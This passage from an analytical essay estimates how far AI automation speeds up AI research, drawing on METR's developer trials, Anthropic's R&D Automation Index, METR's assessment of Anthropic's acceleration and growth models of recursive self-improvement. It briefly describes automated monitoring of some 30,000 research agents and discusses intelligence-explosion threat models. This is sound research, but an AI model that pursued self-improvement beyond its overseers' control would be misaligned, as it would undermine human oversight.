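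With the same 45 percent share, the limit is 1.8, so no task speedup could produce the raw increase of 2.09. The raw figure includes longer hours and other changes at the company, and the human-only part also shrank when people reviewed less. Amdahl's formula treats that part as fixed, but a company can decide that some of it is unnecessary. If the decision is wrong, the resulting bugs and rework will appear after the speedup has been measured.

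### METR's trials with experienced developers

A company's records cannot show what would have happened without AI, so METR has run randomized trials. Its 2025 trial covered 246 open-source coding tasks and randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The result applies to the tools of early 2025. The developers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude models of that time, according to the newsletter Platformer.

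METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, or speedups of about 1.22 and 1.04. The confidence intervals run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones, so both include the possibility of no effect.

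METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back some jobs because they did not want to do them without AI. One wrote of avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Other developers refused to take part at all, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this more common. Suppose the missing jobs made up 30 percent of a developer's hours and AI did them three times as fast, while the other jobs took 4 percent less time. The developer's true speedup would be about 1.3, compared with the 1.04 measured from the other jobs alone.

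Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to record their time, because they worked on other things while waiting for an agent. METR is redesigning its studies, and one option is to assign each developer AI for all of their work or none of it.

Each measurement in these trials covers a single job, including the time to instruct the AI and check its work, so the trials come close to measuring the task speedup, *s*. A slow result therefore has a different cause from a small rise in releases. If *s* is only 1.2, a project can be slow even without a bottleneck at a later stage.

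METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. Compared with the time people actually spent, these estimates implied speedups of 1.5 to 13 times. The analyst considered these figures a soft upper limit and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower. The estimates cover only tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code. If such tasks used to fill 40 percent of someone's week, a 13-fold speedup on all of them would make the whole week's work about 1.6 times as fast.

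### Passing the tests is not enough

Estimates of what AI can do often rely on automatic tests, which check whether code behaves correctly but not whether a project would accept it. According to the title of a March 2026 note by Whitfill and colleagues, linked in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), projects would not merge many of the AI-written pull requests that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of real coding problems.

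The automated share is smaller if people would reject some of the code that passes tests. Suppose AI passes the tests on 80 percent of the work, but people would accept only 60 percent of what passes. AI then finishes 48 percent of the work, and if people had to redo the rest from scratch, the speedup could be at most 1.9 times instead of 5. Even where a repair is enough, someone has to find the changes that need one, which is the review work that piled up at the company He and colleagues studied.

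That company merged AI-written pull requests as often as others. This seems to contradict the note by Whitfill and colleagues, but developers at the company could correct the AI's work before and after opening a pull request, whereas the benchmark tests what the AI produces alone. The company had also loosened its review, so a high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality than it used to be.

### What carries over to AI research

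The clearest lesson for AI research is that measures overstate the gain more the further they are from the final result. The share of code written by AI and the number of merged changes are both far from it. Kwa uses Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code to estimate that coding agents alone have more than doubled its researchers' output, assuming that a line of code is as useful and concise as before. Others at METR disagree. In the GitHub data, lines of code per developer rose about six times as much as commits did, which is a reason to doubt Kwa's assumption.

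People's own estimates show a similar gap between speed and value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how badly developers had judged their own speed in the 2025 trial.

Higher output per person may not make research faster. If a research team behaved like the software company, each developer would produce twice as many changes, but each change would take 22 percent longer to go from first commit to merge. Suppose a line of research needs ten changes, each of which depends on the one before, and that stage used to take 50 hours per change. It would now take 610 hours in total instead of 500, so the research would finish later unless AI saved at least 110 hours before the first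 commits. The team could still pursue twice as many lines of research at once if it had enough good ideas and chips for all of them.

Research laboratories should face the same pressure on review, but they may find it harder to relax their reviews, because a bug in an experiment can mislead researchers for months, whereas developers can fix a faulty app feature after release. But much research code is a prototype that no one will maintain, so it may need less review than a commercial product. Laboratories also write a lot of new code, and the company's gains were largest in its newer repositories.

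Weak demand is the limit on software projects that applies least to AI research, because an AI laboratory uses its own research software and does not depend on the public discovering it. The equivalent limit for a laboratory is the number of experiments worth running and the chips to run them on.

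## What happened to the pace of progress at Anthropic as its automated share rose?

Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led rose from less than 1 percent to 26 percent. In November, METR concluded from the company's internal data that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025. Amdahl's formula can connect these figures with modest assumptions about how much AI speeds up each task. But the connection is loose because improvement sped up before Claude led any noticeable part of the work, and the main measurement covers benchmark scores rather than the speed of research.

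### How Anthropic measures the share

The 26 percent comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September 2026 post that introduced its R&D Automation Index. According to Tadepalli, the index divides research and development into 378 categories and weights each by staff time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate the work on Epoch AI's Automation Levels. Claude did much of the rating.

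| Automation Level | What AI does | Share of the work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Anything from nothing to a smaller part than a collaborator's | Under 10% |
| AL3 | Performs large portions of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4 | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without people | None |

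Anthropic reported a total of more than 90 percent for AL3 and above. The AL3 row is that total minus the 26 percent.

Because the levels are discrete, the index can jump while Claude improves gradually. Suppose each category has a single level, and in one category Claude did 45 percent of the work under close direction in February and 55 percent from a single prompt in August. That category would move from AL3 to AL4 and add its whole weight to the AI-led share, although Claude did only slightly more of the work. If the 378 categories had equal weights, about 100 such moves would produce the entire rise to 26 percent.

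Using Claude as the rater adds another uncertainty. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of letting AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method that other laboratories could follow. A model might rate its own work too generously, or too harshly if the records describe the human's decisions in more detail than the agent's work. A constant bias would distort the level of the index but not its trend. The trend would be distorted if a newer, more generous version of Claude rated the later months, which Anthropic can prevent by having one model rate the records from every month.

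The 26 percent is also too low for Amdahl's formula if Anthropic updates the staff times as Claude takes over work. Suppose AI-led work now takes people a fifth of the time it used to, and everything else takes as long as before. Then the AI-led work that fills 26 of every 100 hours staff now spend on research would once have taken 130 hours, so Claude leads 64 percent of the original 204 hours. The limit on the speedup from AI-led work would be 2.8 instead of 1.35.

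The index clearly rose. Its increase from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is much larger than any plausible drift in the rater or the weights over that time. But uncertainty in the measurement makes the exact figure a poor input for a formula.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after working with the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

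In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes METR's list of what it could see. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute in many areas, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

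In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, which they did. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

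thezvi infers from the redactions that METR was allowed to publish only part of its case and that the full case is stronger. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit them together. The redacted evidence persuaded most of the METR staff who worked on the project, but it did not end their disagreements.

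### How fast the models improved

Overall, METR judges that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published measure of Anthropic's pace of progress is the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

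METR's estimate depends on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them by the codenames METR received. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the system card, or safety documentation, for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still argue that capabilities jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise grew at the old rate. The unreleased models rule out that reading, but outsiders cannot test them.

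Bot Mutiny gives two further results from METR's analysis, which show how much the figure depends on choices about the data.

| Estimate | Growth rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
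| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

At 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain. At 2.9 the company would have made nearly three years of progress in one.

METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. In that case, the true acceleration is probably nearer 1.4 than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make their scores a worse guide to real capabilities. In that case, the estimate from Anthropic's models alone is better.

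Every figure in the table is a ratio, so a low starting rate makes the acceleration look larger. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was a quarter higher than the measured one, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes 1.5, even with the same progress after October 2025.

The index may also overstate progress because it concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Anthropic's tests suggest that Claude is further ahead of people on such tasks than on open-ended ones. With each new model, the company asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small AI model, with the goal and the correctness checks fixed in advance. In May 2025 Claude made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

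Claude has no such clear lead in research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Its best model from November 2025 suggested a better step than the researcher's in 51 percent of cases, and its best model from April 2026 did so in 64 percent. This does not show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher, because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly and another copy of Claude judged the answers. A benchmark made up only of tasks like the code test would therefore overstate the overall advance in Claude's research ability.

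METR also gives reasons why its estimate may be too low. Some growth rates have recently risen further, the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and further automation could speed up progress again. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a fairer summary than 1.9 alone.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

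Faster progress after October 2025 does not by itself show that AI caused it, because a company can also speed up by hiring more people, buying more chips or having a run of good ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

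The timing is the best reason to take that uncertainty seriously. The acceleration METR measures starts in October 2025. Four months later, Claude still led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research, so AI-led work cannot have caused the early part of the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

Research also takes time to reach a finished model. Model 4 completed training in September or October 2026, so its methods must be older than that. Even if research became much faster because Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, little of that gain could have appeared in the benchmark scores by October. If the AI-led work is as productive as the index suggests, its main effect on the pace of progress is still to come.

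AI that assists people could have mattered earlier. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people and less through fully autonomous work, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger role. In the index, too, work done together with Claude under close direction is at least two and a half times as large as the work Claude leads. The AI-led share, which has risen the most and attracted the most attention, therefore probably explains less of the measured acceleration than the AL3 work.

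A stronger test would compare the pace in different months. If AI were responsible for most of the acceleration, progress should have sped up further as the share rose between February and August. METR's main estimate gives only one average rate for the year after October 2025, because a few models a year are not enough to measure the rate month by month. There are signs that some growth rates have recently increased again, which fits the idea that AI's contribution is growing, but METR could not publish most of the evidence behind its view.

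### What the staff estimate

Anthropic's employees believe that AI makes them far more than twice as productive. In the March 2026 poll, their median estimate was a fourfold gain. The Indian Express reports that by October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for the Mythos 5 model a few months earlier.

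METR treats the October figure as very weak evidence. Infobae gives two reasons. People answered informal Slack polls with little effort, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had raised similar problems in May, when it reviewed a survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had used the survey as evidence that its model could not yet automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the wording of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR added that its own earlier studies had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

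Amdahl's formula gives another reason to doubt a 12-fold gain. To become 12 times as productive on a fixed mix of work, a researcher must hand over at least 92 percent of the original hours, even if the AI is instant and nobody checks its results. On Anthropic's index, AI did all or a large part of just over 90 percent of the work in August, mostly under close human direction, so the work still took considerable human time. A 12-fold gain would require AI's share to have risen a great deal by October, or people to have changed what they work on.

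AI has probably changed which projects people work on. Anthropic reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Counting those four years as output would make the reported gain enormous, but no one would have spent four years on those fixes without AI. To avoid this problem, the March poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. Informal polls may not have made the same distinction, which could explain part of the jump from 4 to 12.

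If the estimates were accurate and progress rose in proportion to individual output, the pace would have tripled between March and October. Since progress in March was presumably no slower than before October 2025, the October pace would then be at least three times the historical rate, which is the top of the range that METR finds unsurprising. The staff may still be right about their own tasks. Gains in personal output speed up the company's progress by much less, because researchers wait for the same chips, duplicate one another's work and need the same few people to decide what goes into the next model.

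### Fitting the share to the pace

Amdahl's formula gives a rough check of whether the index and METR's estimate are compatible. Suppose the weights come from before automation, Claude now instantly does the 26 percent of the work that it leads, and everything else takes as long as before. The speedup is then 1/0.74, or 1.35, which is well short of 1.9 and is the most that improving the AI-led work alone could achieve.

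The remaining gain can come from the next 64 percent of the work, where Claude does large portions under close direction. If that work goes 1.5 times as fast, its 64 hours out of every 100 shrink to 42.7. Adding the 10 hours in which AI does little gives 52.7 hours, an overall speedup of 1.9 times.

METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The growth rate rose by 90 percent, and 80 percent of that is 72 percent, so AI's contribution would correspond to a speedup of about 1.7. If the AI-led work is still assumed to be instant, the work under close direction would need to go only 1.3 times as fast to produce that speedup. But people spend some time supervising the AI-led work and checking its results, so the last column of the table assumes that this work goes five times as fast rather than instantly.

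| Overall speedup to explain | Speedup needed on AL3 work, if AI-led work is instant | Speedup needed on AL3 work, if AI-led work is 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (low end of METR's interval) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.7 (the part METR attributes to AI) | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 (high end of the interval) | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Most of these values are believable. AI increased pull requests per developer by a factor of about 1.5 at the software company that He and colleagues studied. METR's trials of individual coding jobs give less support. Their results ranged from jobs taking 19 percent longer to a speedup of about 1.2, but the developers used older tools. The fit is still weak evidence, because there are two unknown task speedups and only one overall figure to match, so almost any overall result between 1.35 and 3 could be made to fit. Still, the 26 percent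 cannot explain a doubling alone, so most of the effect has to come from AI as an assistant.

The index also describes only August, while METR's growth rate is an average over a year in which the AI-led share started near zero. Suppose that in February Claude led 1 percent of the work and worked under close direction on another 89 percent, again with a speedup of 1.5. The overall speedup would have been 1.4, compared with 1.9 in August. The average over the year would then be noticeably lower than 1.9, and other causes would have to explain the difference.

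A larger problem is that Amdahl's formula gives the speed of research work, while the AECI measures how quickly models improve, which also depends on the growth of computing power. If Anthropic's computing power grew at the same rate as before, all of the acceleration in its progress came from better software.

Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in METR's time horizon to better software. If the same split applied to the AECI, computing would supply 0.54 of the old growth rate. To reach 1.9 times the old rate, software progress would have to supply the other 1.36, which is 3.0 times its earlier contribution. To produce only the part of the speedup that METR attributes to AI, software progress would need to be 2.6 times as fast. Even if AI-led work were instant, the work under close direction would then have to go 2.2 times as fast, instead of 1.3 times.

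Research labour also tends to have diminishing returns. Suppose software progress rises with the square root of labour, so that four times the labour doubles progress. A 2.6-fold gain in software progress would then take 6.6 times the effective labour. With 10 percent of the work unchanged, Amdahl's formula gives a 6.6-fold gain only if the work under close direction went about 12 times as fast, which is hard to believe when a person directs each part.

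METR's researchers raise the same difficulty, writing that a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising because diminishing returns and the dependence on computing would require other inputs to grow remarkably. So if the acceleration is real and mostly due to AI, at least one of the assumptions in this calculation is wrong. Software may account for more of the growth than assumed, returns may diminish less, or extra AI work may make up for some human work, as it does in Tadepalli's model when the elasticity of substitution is above zero.

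Anthropic has enough AI labour for such substitution, so a shortage of AI workers is unlikely to be what holds its research back. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. That count does not measure how useful each agent is, so it cannot be used as the amount of AI labour in Tadepalli's formula. Automated monitors check every action the agents take, and a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reach a person. This monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour and does not replace judging whether an experiment's result is right.

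Researchers told Forethought that AI could also save computing power. METR had data on how efficiently Anthropic used its computing power, and improvements in that efficiency would raise benchmark scores with the same number of chips. Researchers' hours would then be a poor measure of AI's contribution, because a single good optimisation can contribute more than months of ordinary work, and the automated share could understate AI's effect on the pace of progress.

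METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, and did not see evidence of significant ones. It is not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Even if progress can continue, the work that only humans do may still limit its speed.

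### What Anthropic and its critics replied

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of the conclusions in METR's report. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". According to him, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default.

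McCandlish also defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for hiding methods, but it is less clear why it should apply to summary figures such as the growth rate of software progress, which would let others test the estimate without telling them how to copy the results. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

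The sharpest criticism was of Anthropic's earlier public statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

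The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the public statement was not clearly false. But readers could not tell from it whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

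Anthropic also had conflicting reasons to care how the figures looked. According to KSL, it was preparing to go public later in November, in what could be the largest initial public offering ever, while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. Faster progress might attract investors but worry regulators, so it is hard to say whether the company would have wanted to overstate or understate its estimates. METR's independence reduces this concern, though METR depends on AI companies for access to the data.

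Other commentators disagreed about how surprising the result was. thezvi thought it was consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said, and was more surprised that so many people, including METR's own team, had expected less. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. thezvi also supported a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted evidence. The public cannot check METR's judgement unless the methods are also revealed to competitors, and a subpoena would address this.

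In a comment that thezvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated the index and calculated that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that the research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes that the categories still at AL3 will be as easy to automate as those that have already moved to AL4. But the last categories to be automated are more likely to be the ones that depend on judgement, where Anthropic sees large gaps in Claude's abilities.

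Anthropic may provide better evidence. McCandlish promised that the company would publish, in the weeks after METR's report, its own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its safety policy. If that analysis separated the growth of software progress from the growth of computing, it would remove the largest gap in the reconciliation. Monthly figures for both the automated share and the pace of progress would show whether they rise together.

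The comparison is not yet possible for other laboratories because METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028, according to the Indian Express, but that target gives no growth rate to compare with Anthropic's 1.9. METR's estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers is not a substitute, because it combines companies that may use AI in their research to very different degrees and tune their models to benchmarks in different ways.

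## At what point does automation make AI progress accelerate?

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. This may be a one-time increase, like the one a factory gets from buying better machines. Or better models may speed up the research that produces the next models, so that the pace keeps rising without more staff or chips. One year of data is not enough to tell which is happening, because the pace rises at first in both cases.

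Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the second case self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the growth rate of AI technology to rise as the technology advances, with human labour and computing power held fixed. If the growth rate falls instead, progress fizzles out, even if it started out very fast.

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI can do all AI research, a company could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so the pace of progress would jump. Whether the pace would then keep rising depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

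Many people use "recursive self-improvement" for both. In a note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, two coauthors at METR (2026) say they avoided the term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth.

### How research capacity becomes progress

Tadepalli links research capacity to the pace of progress with a standard equation from the economics of growth. Divided through by the level of technology, it reads:

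g = δ × R^λ / A^β

Here *g* is the pace of progress, the proportional growth rate of the level of AI technology, *A*. Research capacity is *R*, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1. If it is 1, doubling research capacity doubles the pace. If it is lower, doubling capacity less than doubles the pace, because people and AI agents who work in parallel partly repeat one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find as the technology advances.

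With an illustrative λ of 0.5, ten times the research capacity gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times the pace. A laboratory that has automated 90 percent of its research and reached Amdahl's limit would therefore improve its models about three times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 for research across the whole economy, which would give about 5.6 times the pace. The true value is uncertain because historical data make it hard to separate the effects of duplicated work from those of ideas getting harder to find.

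The higher pace also fades if capacity rises once and then stays the same. Suppose AI technology was doubling every year, research capacity then jumps tenfold, λ is 0.5 and β is 1. The pace immediately rises 3.2-fold, but it falls as *A* rises and returns to its starting level once *A* has grown 3.2-fold, which takes about a year. If staff and chips keep growing as they did before, the pace settles back to its old rate instead of falling below it. In this example, a tenfold gain in capacity moves AI progress forward by a year or two without permanently raising the pace.

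### When AI does all of the research

The pace can keep rising only if progress adds to research capacity. Ord (2026) sets out the simplest case in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose AI does all the research, and *A* measures how efficiently AI systems use their chips. A fixed stock of chips then supplies research labour in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* in the equation makes the pace proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with *A* when λ is greater than β, meaning that the gain in labour outweighs both duplication and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

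Economists write the ratio λ/β as *r*, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If λ is 1 and *r* is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11 percent less time than the one before. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19 percent more time than the one before. Progress therefore speeds up if *r* is even slightly above 1 and slows down if it is even slightly below 1.

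Published central estimates of *r* run from 0.83, for computer chess, to about 1.9, for language models, and most of the ranges around them include 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They stress that this result rests on limited data and simplified models.

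Ord points out that this equation accounts for growth in the amount of AI labour but not in its intelligence. Since AI could also work on making itself smarter, the equation may understate the effect of full automation. It also does not cover a laboratory where people still do part of the research.

### Two conditions for partly automated research

Tadepalli derives conditions for that case. In his model, progress changes AI research in two ways. AI can do more of the tasks, and each chip produces more research on the tasks AI already does. The first gain he calls capability and the second efficiency, which includes doing the same task better. The formulas are:

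1 − p = A^(−μ)

output per unit of compute = c × A^η

When the technology level rises by 1 percent, the human-only share, 1 − *p*, shrinks by μ (mu) percent, and the research output of each unit of compute grows by η (eta) percent. With fixed staff and chips, progress keeps accelerating if and only if both of these hold:

λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

λη / β > 1

Tadepalli calls the left-hand sides the capability returns and the efficiency returns. The conditions require the human-only share to shrink fast enough, and the research output of each unit of compute to grow fast enough, to make up for duplicated work and ideas getting harder to find. The elasticity of substitution, σ, appears only in the capability condition. When AI work replaces human work more easily, the remaining human tasks hold research back less, so their share can shrink more slowly.

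Gains in AI's efficiency and in its share of research tasks can't replace each other. If AI gets ever more efficient but its share stays at 90 percent, research capacity nears the limit set by the remaining human work, and the pace of progress then falls because ideas keep getting harder to find. If AI instead takes over more tasks but gets no more efficient, the amount of AI labour limits capacity. For example, if AI labour is worth ten times the staff's, research capacity can reach at most 11 times that of the staff alone. Capacity is already close to that maximum at a 90 percent share, so raising the share to 99 percent only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

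Tadepalli estimates each return by comparing two growth rates. AI efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and the research staff of AI companies by about 2.4, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Each doubling of total research effort so far has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to produce the next doubling of effort. For capability returns, he uses the rate at which the human-only share shrinks as METR's time horizon grows, counting only the growth that comes from better software. He drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence.

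| | Central estimate | Median of the draws | 95 percent interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both returns are above 1 in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability return is in 37 percent, only the efficiency return is in 7 percent, and neither is in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The central capability estimate of 3.45 is optimistic compared with the median of 2.01, because the values he uses for σ and for the spread of task lengths are both in the upper half of their ranges.

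Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of draws, so the model's result depends mostly on how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a given quality. Progress accelerates indefinitely in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth pools four estimates, and the last column of the table below shows the result each would give alone.

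| What researchers measured | Improvement per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models that reach a fixed score on science questions, after removing hardware gains | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Computing needed to train language models to a fixed level | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Computing needed for image recognition at a fixed level | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| Training gains in language models that do not depend on the model's size | 1.1 times | 0.1 |

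The first row is the closest match to the condition because it concerns the cost of running AI, though its data come from a few open models over a short period. The last row gives the most reason to doubt acceleration. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that language-model training became almost 7,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but that only about a 2.6-fold gain would have appeared at any scale. The rest came from methods that help more in bigger models, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might not get that benefit.

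### Why no single automated share marks the start

Acceleration depends on how fast the human-only share, 1 − *p*, shrinks compared with the growth of research effort. The automated share, *p*, appears in neither condition. With Tadepalli's central values, research effort grows 2.4-fold a year and the human-only share has to shrink by at least 28 percent a year. A laboratory that went from 50 to 65 percent automated in a year would meet that threshold, because its human-only share would fall by 30 percent, but one that went from 90 to 92 percent would miss it, with a fall of only 20 percent. Tadepalli estimates from the time horizon that the human-only share falls by about 69 percent a year.

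The conditions describe the long-run direction of progress. In the short run, its pace also depends on how much AI labour the laboratory has. The next table applies Tadepalli's formula for research capacity with his central estimates. Values above 1 mean progress is speeding up at that moment, and values below 1 mean it is slowing down.

| Automated share | AI labour equal to the staff's | 10 times the staff's | 100 times the staff's |
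|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 2.89 | 3.31 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 2.01 | 3.02 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| 99% | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.06 |

At a 90 percent share, progress may be slowing, holding steady or speeding up. The table's highest figures are for the lowest shares. When AI does few tasks and AI labour is plentiful, automating another task relieves a bottleneck. When AI does most tasks, AI labour is scarce and progress depends on efficiency, where returns are only just above 1. As the technology advances, the figure for every case tends towards 1.07.

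These figures assume that the human-only share shrinks at the same proportional rate at every level, and they leave out the chips that experiments need. They are therefore not forecasts, and a laboratory at 30 percent cannot infer from them that its progress is speeding up. But they show why even an exact measurement of the automated share is not enough to determine whether a laboratory's progress has begun to speed up further progress.

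### Is full automation necessary?

A well-known argument by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones sets a much higher threshold. They studied automation in the whole economy and stressed full automation as the condition for explosive growth, because essential tasks that stay slow eventually limit the overall pace (the Baumol effect). On this view, a laboratory that had automated 99 percent of its research would still need to automate the last 1 percent before its progress could become explosive.

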